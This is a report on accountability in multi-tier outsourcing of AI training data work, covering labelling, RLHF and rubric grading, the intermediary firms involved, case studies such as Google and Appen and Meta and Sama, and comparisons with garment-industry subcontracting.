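# Accountability in the Multi-Tier Outsourcing of AI Training Data Work

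## Who does the human work behind AI models, and through which companies?

Data work is the human work of producing or checking the data AI models learn from. People collect and label this data, write example answers for chatbots, and rank or grade what models produce. AI companies use their own staff for some of this work but buy much of it from outsourcing firms, online platforms and agencies that recruit specialists. Some of these suppliers subcontract part of the work. This arrangement leaves room for dispute over who is responsible for workers' pay and conditions, how good the data is, and whether outsiders can ever find out who shaped a model's behaviour and on whose instructions.

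Outsourced data work is older than chatbots. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 50,000 people labelled ImageNet, the collection of 14 million images behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. They worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website Amazon opened in 2005 for outsourcing small tasks. Today the workforce numbers in the millions, disproportionately in the poorer countries of the Global South, according to *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report by Germany's development agency, GIZ. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the newer recruits.

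### Four tasks

The simplest task is labelling an image. For example, a worker draws a line around each item of clothing in a photograph of a bedroom and tags it. A model trained on enough labelled pictures learns to find clothing in pictures it has never seen. With street scenes, it can learn to tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. The labelling guidelines, the written instructions for the job, should settle whether a shirt's reflection in a mirror counts as a shirt, but Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* gives this case as an example of the conflicting instructions that workers receive.

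Language models, by contrast, are first trained on huge amounts of raw text, which needs no labels. Human work comes in afterwards, during supervised fine-tuning, when people write good answers to requests and the developer trains the model further on these pairs so that it learns to answer in the same way. *You Could Be Next*, Josh Dzieza's 2026 report for The Verge and New York Magazine, opens with Katya (a pseudonym), who did this work after AI had automated much of the content marketing she had trained for. Along with several hundred others, she invented questions that a user might put to a chatbot, wrote the ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal; a single task could take hours. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* excerpts the report in English, and 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) carries it in Chinese.

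In a preference comparison, the worker reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, without having to write anything. For example, if the question is how to complain to a landlord about damp, one answer might be correct but curt, and the other friendly but wrong on a point of law. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer by how likely people are to prefer it. The developer then has the main model produce answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the main model to produce answers that score higher. This process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, applies workers' judgements to answers that no worker has read.

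Rubric grading grew out of a problem with training chatbots on people's ratings. The chatbots became good at sounding clever but stayed unreliable, as 凤凰网's version of Dzieza's report explains. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, which lets a model learn by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars for rubrics, which are detailed checklists of what a good piece of work contains. A worker marks a model's answer against the rubric line by line, and the model can then learn from the mark as it would from a test of whether code runs.

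Much other work has developed around rubrics. Some people grade other people's rubrics. Others write out each step they took to reach an ideal answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, or look for requests that make the model fail. In what the data company Mercor calls "world-building", teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants role-play a business, producing a hundred or more emails, minutes and forecasts for, in one case, an imaginary mining company considering a move into data centres. Another team then uses the documents to try to make a model fail. One of these teams was called "management consulting world No. 133", and its members could only guess from the name how many others there were.

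### The companies in between

The lead firm is the company at the top of a chain, whose product the work is for and whose purchasing terms shape the rest of the chain. Any company between the lead firm and the worker is an intermediary. A contractor's tier is its distance from the lead firm, so tier 1 contracts with the lead firm directly, tier 2 contracts with tier 1, and so on.

Outsourcing firms are the most conventional intermediaries. They employ people, usually in offices and under human supervisors, and sell their work to clients as a service. Many began with call centres. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) worked with the African Content Moderators Union to identify 17 companies in the African trade, ten of which currently operate on the continent, across 43 of its 55 countries. Their paper, *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, also reports a survey of 81 workers.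 Of the 63 who gave the length of their contract, 35% had contracts of six to twelve months, 24% had contracts of less than three months, and 11% had no contract. Of the 58 who answered on pay, 72% earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590.

Those percentages need care. The union passed the questionnaire round its own network, most respondents had already left the industry, and 96% had been content moderators, who screen posts on social media, with only about a quarter also or solely labelling data. Nearly all the contracts of under three months came from one firm, Sama. So this is a picture of Kenyan ex-moderators more than of African data workers. (The paper's headcounts are best left alone: it credits one company, Africashore, with 3,047,956 employees.)

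Crowdwork platforms distribute tasks online to workers they treat as independent contractors. They pay by the task and promise no hours. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in the Colombian city of Medellín, told AFP (2025) that she works for five of them, earning between 5 and 25 US cents a task. Software does most of the supervising. On Remotasks, which belongs to the data company Scale AI, a timer runs during each task, and a task left unfinished too long appears to go back into the pool for other workers. Former Scale AI employees have said that pay there varied with the number of workers available and the urgency of the order, according to Privacy International. Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, the original crowdwork platform, to new customers in July 2026, as The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reported, and it stopped taking work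 on September 30, according to its own help page.

Marketplaces for expert contractors are somewhere between a platform and a staffing agency. Workers have talked most about Mercor. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 to match technology companies with engineers abroad, then turned to training data when AI developers kept asking for specialists. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, and it now wants Chinese AI developers as clients too, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

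Katya found the work through a recruiter, Crossing Hurdles, which advertised copywriting at $45 an hour or more. After an interview with an AI named Melvin, she signed a contract, underwent a background check and installed monitoring software. The pay was good, but the contract guaranteed no hours. Managers paused her first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. A later project, nearly identical but harder, paid $8 an hour less. The monitoring software times work to the second, and workers may lose pay for time it classes as unproductive. The company says it needs the software to keep accurate records and to stop people from having AI do the work.

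Developers can also buy human labour through the cloud services where they rent computing. Silva (2026) examined this in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that researches multinational corporations. Amazon recommends labelling vendors such as Cogito, iMerit and Quadrant on its cloud marketplace. Google has built the human evaluation services of Labelbox, in which it holds an investment, into its own AI platform, and Microsoft hosts a crowdsourcing system that connects to Appen, Clickworker and OneForma. A developer can order human reviewers through these services much as it orders storage, while the vendor that supplies the workers still handles their contracts, pay and supervision. Amazon's promotional material describes screening vendors for security and for whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements,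 but Silva found no indication that Amazon considers labour conditions. Amazon also used to offer Mechanical Turk's workers through two of its cloud tools, but that option ended when the site closed, after Silva's report.

### SOMO's map of suppliers

The cloud findings are part of a larger study published in March 2026. Silva searched press reports, trade union statements and company publications for companies that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and found at least 30 in total. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft appear to use 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, but this does not reliably show where their workers are. The whole market is much larger, with almost 500 companies active in AI data collection and labelling listed on Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies.

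The map's count of 30 suppliers is a minimum, because it includes only those that a newspaper, union or company has mentioned publicly. Silva describes the map as likely incomplete. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used, and Scale AI would not confirm to SOMO that it works for Amazon. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample. The map also doesn't show working conditions at each supplier. That requires company-by-company research, and Fairwork, an academic project that scores platforms, had rated only four of the 30. The map's main limit for studying layers of outsourcing is that it ends at the supplier. It lists Appen as a supplier to Microsoft, but it cannot show whether Appen subcontracted any of Microsoft's work.

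Ownership also complicates the relationships between these companies. Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, and at least nine other data work companies have taken investment from one or more of the five. Scale AI told SOMO that it remains independent.

### From a French shop to Antananarivo

In *The problem with annotation*, Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli (2023) reconstructed the whole production chain of two AI systems, a checkout terminal for canteens and a detector of shoplifters. They interviewed 26 data workers and eight employees of French start-ups.

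A French retail chain had "smart" cameras that were meant to alert security staff automatically when a customer seemed to be stealing. Tubaro and colleagues report that people on the outskirts of Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, detected the shoplifting manually. They call this AI impersonation, in which humans do the work of an algorithm that is not yet reliable, and note that it can be a first step towards training a real one.

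Two companies usually stand between the shop and those workers. A French start-up sells the AI system, and a Malagasy company employs the people who annotate or watch. The start-up rents hosting and computing power from large American technology companies. Le Ludec and Cornet describe this arrangement in *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions*, published in The Conversation, drawing on wider fieldwork that included 22 Parisian firms, ten Malagasy firms and a questionnaire to 296 workers. Each level keeps a share of the money. Most of the workers earned between 96 and 126 euros a month, while their team supervisors earned eight to ten times as much. Three-quarters of the workers had at least some higher education.

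The Malagasy company is formally the worker's employer, but the two researchers found that French clients managed the workforce almost directly and put in middle managers who looked after the start-ups' interests. Job security is less clear. The Conversation's article says workers in the formal sector are generally permanent staff, whereas Tubaro and colleagues, a team that includes the same two researchers, write that contracts are often short because foreign demand fluctuates.

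Madagascar already had tax-free zones, which it created in 1989 for the textile industry. French people own 26 of the 48 digital service companies in these zones, and Malagasy people own nine. The Pulitzer Center's *Workplace Surveillance* (2025) later followed the same route, starting from a list of 771 French AI start-ups. Its journalist met annotators in Madagascar who had worked on theft-detection software for Veesion, a French company. This supports the academics' account, though the journalist used their research as a guide.

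### Why chains differ from place to place

The pattern in Madagascar is one of several. Tubaro and colleagues compare it with those in France and Venezuela, using 908 questionnaires from a French platform, 294 from Madagascar and 2,428 from Spanish and Latin American workers on two international platforms.

The French respondents mostly worked alone at home for French clients, and two-thirds had another job. In Madagascar, home internet is too expensive for this, so small and medium companies with offices do most of the work, on projects that can last for years. Venezuela had no outsourcing industry to build on. When its currency collapsed, educated people individually joined international platforms to earn dollars. They took work that others refused, solving the puzzles websites use to block bots for $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand, or selling sets of selfies for face recognition at $3 to $5.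 They also needed a string of brokers and payment companies to get the money out. One platform limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in international projects, partly because of concerns about quality. The researchers attributed the quality problems to power cuts, slow internet and old computers.

The team explains the variety by suggesting that lead firms match the chain to the task. Bulk data that anyone can produce goes to marketplaces, where a client can take on a crowd of workers for a week with no further obligation. Work that involves confidential material or a company's own technology goes to firms with lasting relationships, and European clients justify their steadier contracts in Madagascar by the better quality they get. This explanation is plausible, but the team gathered its data differently in each country and rules out strict comparison.

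### Where a second tier is on record

The same study describes the longest chain yet documented company by company. A worker in France checked whether a voice assistant had correctly interpreted what its users said. The lead firm, an American technology company, used a Chinese platform, which posted the job on a Japanese website and hired a Spanish subcontractor to recruit. A contractor in Italy managed the day-to-day work. The job therefore involved four intermediaries in four countries. This is a single case, and nobody has measured how common such chains are.

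Lower tiers of subcontracting are also documented in Madagascar, but without company names. Formal businesses that are short of workers pass their excess work to informal ones, a practice Le Ludec and Cornet call cascade subcontracting. Some workers with high ratings on international platforms also take tasks from those platforms and share them with relatives and friends in living rooms and cybercafés, without officially employing them.

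Other companies that look like extra tiers may not be. Scale AI owned Remotasks, but Kenyan workers on Remotasks did not know this, and neither company's website mentioned the other. Crossing Hurdles sent Katya to Mercor, but nothing suggests that it took part in the work itself.

For the large American companies, the first tier of outsourcing is well documented, but lower tiers are mostly presumed. CWA, the American communications union, describes "long chains of suppliers and online platforms", and Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* describes multiple layers of outsourcing, but their concrete examples each have only one intermediary: Telus for Google and Sama for Meta. Lower tiers may well exist, but workers are badly placed to confirm this. Project managers at Mercor speak only of "the client", so Katya could not have known whether that was a lead firm or another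 intermediary. For *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, Dias (2026) spent a year mapping platforms such as Appen, OneForma and Telus, and also had trouble identifying clients. One Telus project, called "Spoofy Doo", paid Egyptians $50 to record imitation security-camera footage for a client Dias could not identify.

### What accountability means

Critics often say that these outsourcing chains lack accountability, which can mean many things. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined the term for a study of European government, and the definition also works for companies. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor, superior or journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

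Bovens treats consequences as part of accountability because without them an actor is merely volunteering information, though some scholars would leave them out. The consequences need not be legal penalties, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose bad conduct and leave it to parliament to act. Transparency is not enough for accountability, since a company can publish a great deal without any particular body being able to question it. Consulting people in advance does not count as accountability either, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done.

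SOMO's correspondence with seven companies before publication shows how the test applies. Amazon cited its supply chain standards, Appen described new pay rates, and Scale AI disputed the criticism. SOMO could question and judge the companies, but none of them was obliged to reply. A supplier's relationship with its client, by contrast, has all of Bovens's elements, because the client can demand an explanation, reject the work and take the contract elsewhere. A supervisor can call the worker in Antananarivo to account in the same way, but the worker has no comparable means of questioning the start-up in Paris, or the shop.

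## How does each added contractor weaken responsibility?

A company that employs its own data workers in one country may treat them badly, but the workers know its name, a labour inspector can visit it, and a court can order it to pay. This arrangement has all the elements of accountability that Bovens describes: an actor, a forum that can question and judge it, and possible consequences. Adding a contractor between the company and the workers can remove any one of these elements, even if the others remain.

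### What stops at the contract boundary

As contractors are added, the lead firm's name is often the first information to be lost. Katya, who worked through Mercor, knew the firm only as "the client", and outsiders seldom know more. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used automated searches, starting from 36 model developers, to extract the names of about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, such as news articles, press releases and company blogs. A labelling subcontract that neither party announces will not appear in such sources, and the team warns that private deals are missing. An article in Tech Policy Press says some contracts also pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens, but it names none of these companies.

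Information can fail to pass between workers and clients even when everyone knows who the client is. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 52 people who had ordered data work through crowdwork platforms about how they chose and checked workers. Many had naive ideas of who the workers were and relied on improvised test tasks to sort good workers from bad. A worker who spots a fault in the data needs to reach someone who can fix it, and on these platforms the message often has to go through the intermediary. Students on a graduate methods course did most of the interviewing, and some of the clients were academics, so the findings may not apply to a lead firm with a large standing contract.

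Non-disclosure agreements stop workers from sharing information outside the chain of contractors. They have a legitimate purpose, since data workers see unreleased products and other people's private information. But an agreement broad enough to protect a product launch may also stop a worker from describing the job to a union or a journalist.

Outsourcing can also make it unclear which court or regulator has authority. GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote from expert interviews and consultations in three regions, found that the obstacles differed by region. African participants regarded Kenya's data protection law as a regional model but thought it weak on data that crosses borders. South Asian participants said responsibility was split among technology, labour and commerce ministries, and that the law did not recognise many data workers as employees.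 A lead firm can also dispute a court's authority over it. When content moderators sued in Kenya, Meta argued that the court could not rule on a foreign company that did not employ them, but a judge rejected this in 2023, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

Consequences move down a chain of contractors more easily than up it, because a company can usually punish only a party it has a contract with. The worker at the bottom has no contract with the lead firm and cannot pass a loss on to anyone else.

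An extra contractor can occasionally strengthen accountability. A Kenyan court can summon an outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi as a local employer, but someone working from home for a foreign crowdwork platform may have no local employer.

### Many hands, fissured workplaces and modules

Scholars have explained the loss of responsibility in three main ways, and each explanation points to a different remedy.

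In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures of programming, safety design and testing. Responsibility can be unclear even when nobody is trying to avoid it. In data work, a manager at the lead firm might write unclear labelling guidelines, a supplier might set too fast a pace, and a tired worker might draw the box in the wrong place. All three contributed to the error, and each can blame the others. The remedy is to decide beforehand who is responsible for what. Nissenbaum also favoured strict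 liability for some software, under which the producer pays for harm without anyone having to prove fault.

In *The Fissured Workplace* (2014), David Weil, an economist who later ran the US government's wage enforcement agency, describes how American hotel chains, fast-food brands and cable companies handed employment over to contractors and franchisees but kept detailed standards for the work and ways of checking it. One motive was cost. Another was that people with the same employer compare their wages, so a company that wants to pay cleaners much less than its other staff has a reason to let someone else employ them. On this account, responsibility weakens because the lead firm keeps control of the work but sheds the duties that normally come with it, not because responsibility is spread among many parties. The remedy is to assign those duties to whichever firm controls the work.

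The newest explanation is that engineers build AI from modules, ready-made parts they can use without knowing how they work. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers who worked this way for a paper published in 2023. The engineers often thought that questions about harm belonged to whoever came before or after them in the chain. In the same year, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh described an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company can't see the rest of its own supply chain. Both papers are mainly about software and AI services, so applying them to data workers is a small extension. A labelled dataset ordered through a cloud marketplace is also a module, and the engineer who receives it has no practical need to ask who made it or what they earned.

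These accounts differ on how much it would help to publish the name of every firm in a chain. If the main problem is many hands, an accurate list should help a great deal. If it is modularity, a list will help only when someone has the job of reviewing it. If Weil is right, the lead firm could be publicly identified and still avoid the duties of an employer.

Cen and colleagues trace fragmented liability to a benign cause, which is that organisations specialise because it is efficient. GIZ goes further than Weil and describes the whole arrangement as designed for evasion. However, the GIZ report has better evidence of effects than of motives, and workers can lose a remedy whether or not anyone planned it.

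### How control stays at the top

Grace (a pseudonym) worked nights for Sama in Nairobi, training Meta's AI systems. Grace arrived at 10 p.m., checked in biometrically and logged on to Zoho, which Sama used to monitor attendance. According to Grace's account, published by Tech Policy Press in June 2026, all the other software was Meta's, including a system that recorded everything from bathroom breaks to productivity. On this account, Meta could supervise Grace's shift in detail even though the employment contract was with Sama. The account comes from one worker, and neither company responded to Tech Policy Press before publication.

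A lead firm can also control a supplier without monitoring its workers. Silva found data work companies that got between 14% and 48% of their revenue from a single client. Telus, one of Google's suppliers, lists the loss of major contracts among its business risks and notes that large clients may push for lower prices. A buyer in this position can limit wages without setting them, because it can set a price, a volume and a deadline and leave the supplier to work out what it can pay. The supplier then announces the wage and usually has the duties of an employer as well.

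Clients rarely depend on a contractor as much as it depends on them. When Meta bought into Scale AI in June 2025, OpenAI was already winding down its work with the company and confirmed that it would leave. Fortune (2025) reported that Scale had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs. Google also left, reportedly to keep Meta from learning its plans. Silva cites reports that Google had brought in $150 million, around a fifth of Scale's revenue. Scale's clients could leave within days, and a month after Meta's investment Scale announced cuts of 200 employees and 500 contractors. Scale told SOMO that no evidence linked the investment to its contributors' earnings or the work available to them.

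### Google and Appen

Appen, an Australian company, supplied Google with raters, who assessed the quality of its products and later helped train the model now called Gemini. US raters on the project earned $10 an hour. They could not work more than 29 hours a week, which left them without health insurance or sick leave, according to KQED. In February 2023, about 50 Google workers gathered at Google's headquarters as part of a campaign for better terms. Google's spokesperson replied that suppliers managed all the raters' terms of employment, including pay and benefits.

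The campaign won a raise. Alba (2023), in *Thousands of Google contractors just got a raise after union protested*, reported the union's announcement of it at the end of that month, and Silva gives the new rate as $14.50 an hour.

About a year later, in January 2024, Google told Appen that it was ending the contract and that all projects would stop by 19 March. Appen's shares fell by as much as 41% after it announced this, Business News Australia reported. Google had accounted for $82.8 million of Appen's $273 million in revenue in 2023, about 30%, and Appen said it had not known about the decision beforehand, according to NBC Philadelphia. The union estimated that the decision would affect at least 2,000 subcontracted workers. Appen then cut its costs by $13.5 million and its own staff by at least 100. Nobody has published a count of the freelance raters who lost work.

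IBTimes UK's *Google Part Ways With Key Partner In Bard Development* quotes Google as saying it ended the partnership because it wanted its vendor operations to be as efficient as possible. Google also told the Guardian that the work would go to new suppliers. The Alphabet Workers Union said this is what AI work looks like when workers have no say in it.

None of these reports contains evidence that Google punished the raters for winning a pay rise. Google may have had complaints about quality, or may have wanted different vendors for reasons unrelated to pay. Still, a pay rise makes a supplier more expensive unless the supplier absorbs the cost, and a client reviewing efficiency will presumably consider cost. Raters who organise at a supplier therefore risk the client moving the work elsewhere, which it can do without dismissing anyone itself.

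The figures are public largely because Appen is a listed company and reported the loss of the contract to the Australian stock exchange. Shareholders learned the contract's size and end date from that report. Many raters depended on the same contract but had no comparable channel for this information.

### Meta, Sama and the smart glasses

Meta first hired Sama for data labelling in 2017. Nine years later, Sama's staff in Nairobi were labelling footage from the cameras in Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to train Meta's AI to interpret what they record. The Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten revealed the glasses work on 27 February 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses*.

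Workers had told the Swedish journalists about clips of people undressing, having sex and handling bank cards. "We see everything – from living rooms to naked bodies," one said, as quoted by The Decoder. The footage came from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training, according to Fortune (2026), but one worker doubted that the people in the more intimate clips knew the glasses were recording.

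The flow of information had already failed by this stage. Workers had no way to flag footage they thought was filmed without consent, and they risked their jobs if they refused to label it, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. Sama's contracts typically included non-disclosure agreements. The people in the clips did not know that someone in Nairobi was watching. The two newspapers became the forum because the workers took their information there, at some risk.

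The workers faced consequences before any regulator or court had examined anything. Grace told Tech Policy Press that around midnight on the day the story came out, Meta cleared the task queues used by Sama's staff. A hunt for the sources followed, with a warning that anyone found would be dealt with.

In early March, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote to Meta to ask how it handled the footage. On 31 March, Kenya's regulator confirmed that it was investigating on its own initiative, and more than 150 organisations signed a letter supporting the investigation, HapaKenya reported. In the United States, the Clarkson Law Firm brought a class action accusing Meta of falsely advertising the glasses as private. The firm later amended the complaint to refer to bystanders the glasses had recorded, Fortune (2026) reported in September.

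All these forums were concerned with the footage. A privacy regulator can ask Meta how long it stores a video of someone undressing, but the labeller's job security is outside its remit. The American lawsuit relies partly on what the workers disclosed, but it seeks redress for consumers. Kenya's employment court could hear a dismissal claim, and it already had the moderators' cases, which began in 2022. No single forum covered the footage, the commercial contract and the jobs together.

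On 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi, most of whom worked on the Meta project. They had six days' notice, according to The Next Web. Sama said that Meta had formally ended a "major engagement", according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work, and was following the redundancy rules in Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act. Sama's country lead, Annepeace Alwala, said in TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* that changes in client programmes were standard in the industry, and promised counselling and help with the transition. Grace said that counselling was the only thing offered, and that she had seen the counsellors having lunch with senior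 management.

Meta's reason for ending the engagement is disputed. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, but declined to say which standards or when it had made the assessment. Sama said the decision surprised it and that nobody had told it of any failure beforehand. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of retaliating against people who had spoken out, and said the only standards at issue were "standards of secrecy". Meta did not respond to that accusation, according to The Next Web. Grace said staff had heard at work that the exposé was the reason. HapaKenya suggested that Meta might have been distancing itself from the place under investigation.

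The timing fits Wambalo's account, but it fits others too. If workers described confidential footage to reporters, Meta could regard that as a breach of its security standards, so "standards" and "secrecy" might describe the same event. Meta might also have had older complaints about quality that it never passed on. The contract, the termination notice and Sama's performance records would largely settle the matter, but none of them is public. The explanation therefore also failed at tier 1, because Sama, if its statement is true, did not know what it had done wrong even though it held the contract.

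By then it was also unclear which company was accountable to the workers. Meta said that Sama was the employer, and Sama pointed to its compliance with Kenyan law. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation, raised the question again in November when it called for compensation. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) summarises its argument that the present model leaves workers pursuing a contractor while another company benefits. TIME (2026) reported the same month that Sama was liquidating. Sama may now have little left to pay workers with claims against it, which makes Meta's claim not to be their employer matter more.

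Weil's explanation fits this case better than the other two. Everyone involved knew that Meta was the client, much as everyone knew that Appen's raters worked on Google's products. This helped journalists and regulators decide whom to question, but it did not make Meta responsible for the notice period. The other two explanations may fit better in long chains where nobody knows the client, such as the voice-assistant job with four intermediaries.

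### The case for outsourcing

AI developers have good reasons to buy data work from outside. A project may need hundreds of people this month and none the next, and a developer that hired them all directly would have to pay them to wait or keep dismissing them. A supplier with several clients can move them between projects. Suppliers can also provide a wider range of languages and expertise. Appen has had about a million freelancers in more than 170 countries, whereas no AI developer could sensibly keep permanent staff in every language for a few hours of work a month. A company that runs data projects all year should also become better at recruiting, training and checking workers than one that does so occasionally, an advantage of specialisation that Cen and colleagues describe.

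The jobs can be good by local standards. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) describes a randomised trial by the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's AI training. Training combined with a referral to a job at Sama raised monthly earnings by 37% overall and by 60% among women, and cut unemployment by 10 percentage points. Training without the referral made no difference to earnings or employment after two and a half years, so the gain seems to have come from access to the job. Sama's centre paid about $301 a month with benefits, roughly two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage.

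This is strong evidence that Sama's jobs were better than what most applicants would otherwise have found. But the trial did not compare outsourced jobs with jobs at Meta, and it took place while Sama was hiring for a large client. Vota, who once promoted this kind of work as a route out of poverty, points out that nobody has measured what happens when more than a thousand people with the same skills start looking for work in one city in the same month. After more than a decade at Sama, Grace earned only 30,000 shillings a month, about $230, before tax.

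Lead firms can also write protections for workers into their contracts. Amazon says its supply chain standards cover every supplier and require safe conditions and respectful treatment. Google has guidelines for the ethical sourcing of data work. Microsoft commissioned or carried out an assessment of human rights in its AI supply chain, which identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks. Silva says these steps could be good, but outsiders can't judge their effect because the companies disclose so little about their vendors.

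### Do these reasons require a loss of accountability?

Uneven demand justifies temporary contracts, but it is a weaker reason for ending them almost without warning. Meta had used Sama for nine years, and Google's rating work continued with other suppliers after Appen lost it. Both clients had a lasting need for the labour but bought it on terms that let them leave quickly. A longer notice period, or a termination fee that the supplier had to pass on to its workers, would still let clients leave but would make leaving more expensive.

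The need for languages and local expertise is a reason for a lead firm to hire a company in Nairobi or Manila, but not to hide its identity from the workers. Confidentiality is a better argument for the secrecy, since rivals could learn from a list of projects, and Google reportedly left Scale AI over this worry. But a company can keep a secret from its competitors and still disclose it to a regulator or a court. It could also give workers a protected way to report problems directly to the client, which would have been useful to someone labelling footage of a stranger in the bathroom.

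Supplier standards show that a lead firm can impose terms on companies further down the chain, but they don't necessarily give workers anything to enforce. In the Sama case, Meta cited its standards as grounds for ending the work, and the people who lost their jobs could not find out which standards it meant.

Joan Kinyua, the president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, believes that workers employed directly by Meta would have better pay and protection. She may well be right, but direct employment would not have guaranteed their jobs, because companies close their own departments too. As the employer, though, Meta would have made the decision to cut the jobs and also owed the workers notice and severance pay, and been answerable to them in court. Outsourcing could preserve much of this accountability if the lead firm accepted some of these duties by contract, or if the law imposed them,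 as due diligence laws partly attempt to do.

Cost, which GIZ considers the basic motive for outsourcing, is the hardest reason to reconcile with accountability. A lead firm could answer for how its supplier treats workers and still keep the savings that come from lower local wages and the supplier's efficiency. But some of the savings may come from avoiding an employer's obligations, and those would shrink if the firm took the obligations back on. Outsiders cannot tell how large each part is without seeing the contracts and the suppliers' accounts.

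## What does research on garment and logistics subcontracting show?

Clothing brands outsourced production long before AI companies outsourced data work, and researchers have seen far more of the brands' records. These brands often say they did not know who was making their products. In parcel delivery, Amazon sets its contractors' routes and deadlines but says it does not employ their drivers. Data work can involve both problems.

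### How an order reached Tazreen

On 24 November 2012, a fire at Tazreen Fashions, a clothing factory on the outskirts of Dhaka, Bangladesh, killed at least 112 workers. Survivors told Human Rights Watch (2013) that managers had ordered them to stay at work after the alarm sounded, and that staff had locked the exits on several floors. The factory had been making clothes for Walmart, although Walmart had removed it from its list of authorised suppliers.

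Quadir, reporting for Reuters from Dhaka that December, traced how one Walmart order reached the Tazreen factory. Walmart bought from Success Apparel, a New York company (tier 1), which placed the order with Simco, a Bangladeshi manufacturer that Walmart had approved (tier 2). Simco subcontracted 7% of the 360,000 pieces to Tuba Group (tier 3), whose main factory had passed a Walmart audit. Tuba then moved this work to Tazreen, another of its factories, whose fire safety certificate had expired in June. Until that last move, the work was with factories that had passed Walmart's checks.

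Walmart said that a supplier had subcontracted the work without authorisation. Success said it found out about Tuba only after the fire. Tazreen's owner said he did not know the clothes were for Walmart, according to Street Sense Media's *Apparel Factory Fire Reveals Big Brands' Shadowy Supply Chains*, a republished Reuters investigation.

Simco knew before the fire that Tuba had moved the work to Tazreen. Its chairman told Reuters that when he found out, he asked for the fabric back, recovered most of it, and asked the garment manufacturers' association to help stop the rest. The association confirmed this and said it was still trying to intervene when the factory burned. On these accounts, the tier 2 company took the problem to a trade association, but its own client never heard about it.

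Walmart's lack of knowledge is easier to believe for this order than for the factory as a whole. Firstpost reported that, according to Walmart, its audits in May and December 2011 had both rated Tazreen "orange" for violations. Documents that activists found after the fire suggest that intermediaries had placed at least six orders there for Walmart in the previous 12 months. In a letter to Walmart's chief executive, Human Rights Watch listed suspected orders and named several suppliers. It asked when Walmart had removed the factory from its authorised list and how the orders could have continued afterwards. Walmart did not reply, and some of the orders may have come before the removal. If even a few came later, Walmart's suppliers either did not know about its decision or ignored it.

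### Rana Plaza and Benetton's supplier list

Five months after the fire, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Benetton, the Italian clothing company, first said that none of the factories inside were its suppliers. After photographs showed its labels in the rubble, the company admitted to an order. Its chief executive later said that an Indian supplier had subcontracted two orders totaling about 200,000 shirts to New Wave Style, a manufacturer in the building, according to The Huffington Post's *In First Interview Since Bangladesh Factory Collapse, Benetton CEO Confirms Company's Tie* (2013).

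Benetton seems to have known where the shirts would be made, so this case doesn't quite fit the description of unauthorised subcontracting. A Benetton executive told The Huffington Post that the Indian supplier had offered to move some of its work to Bangladesh, and that Benetton had commissioned an assessment of New Wave before placing its order.

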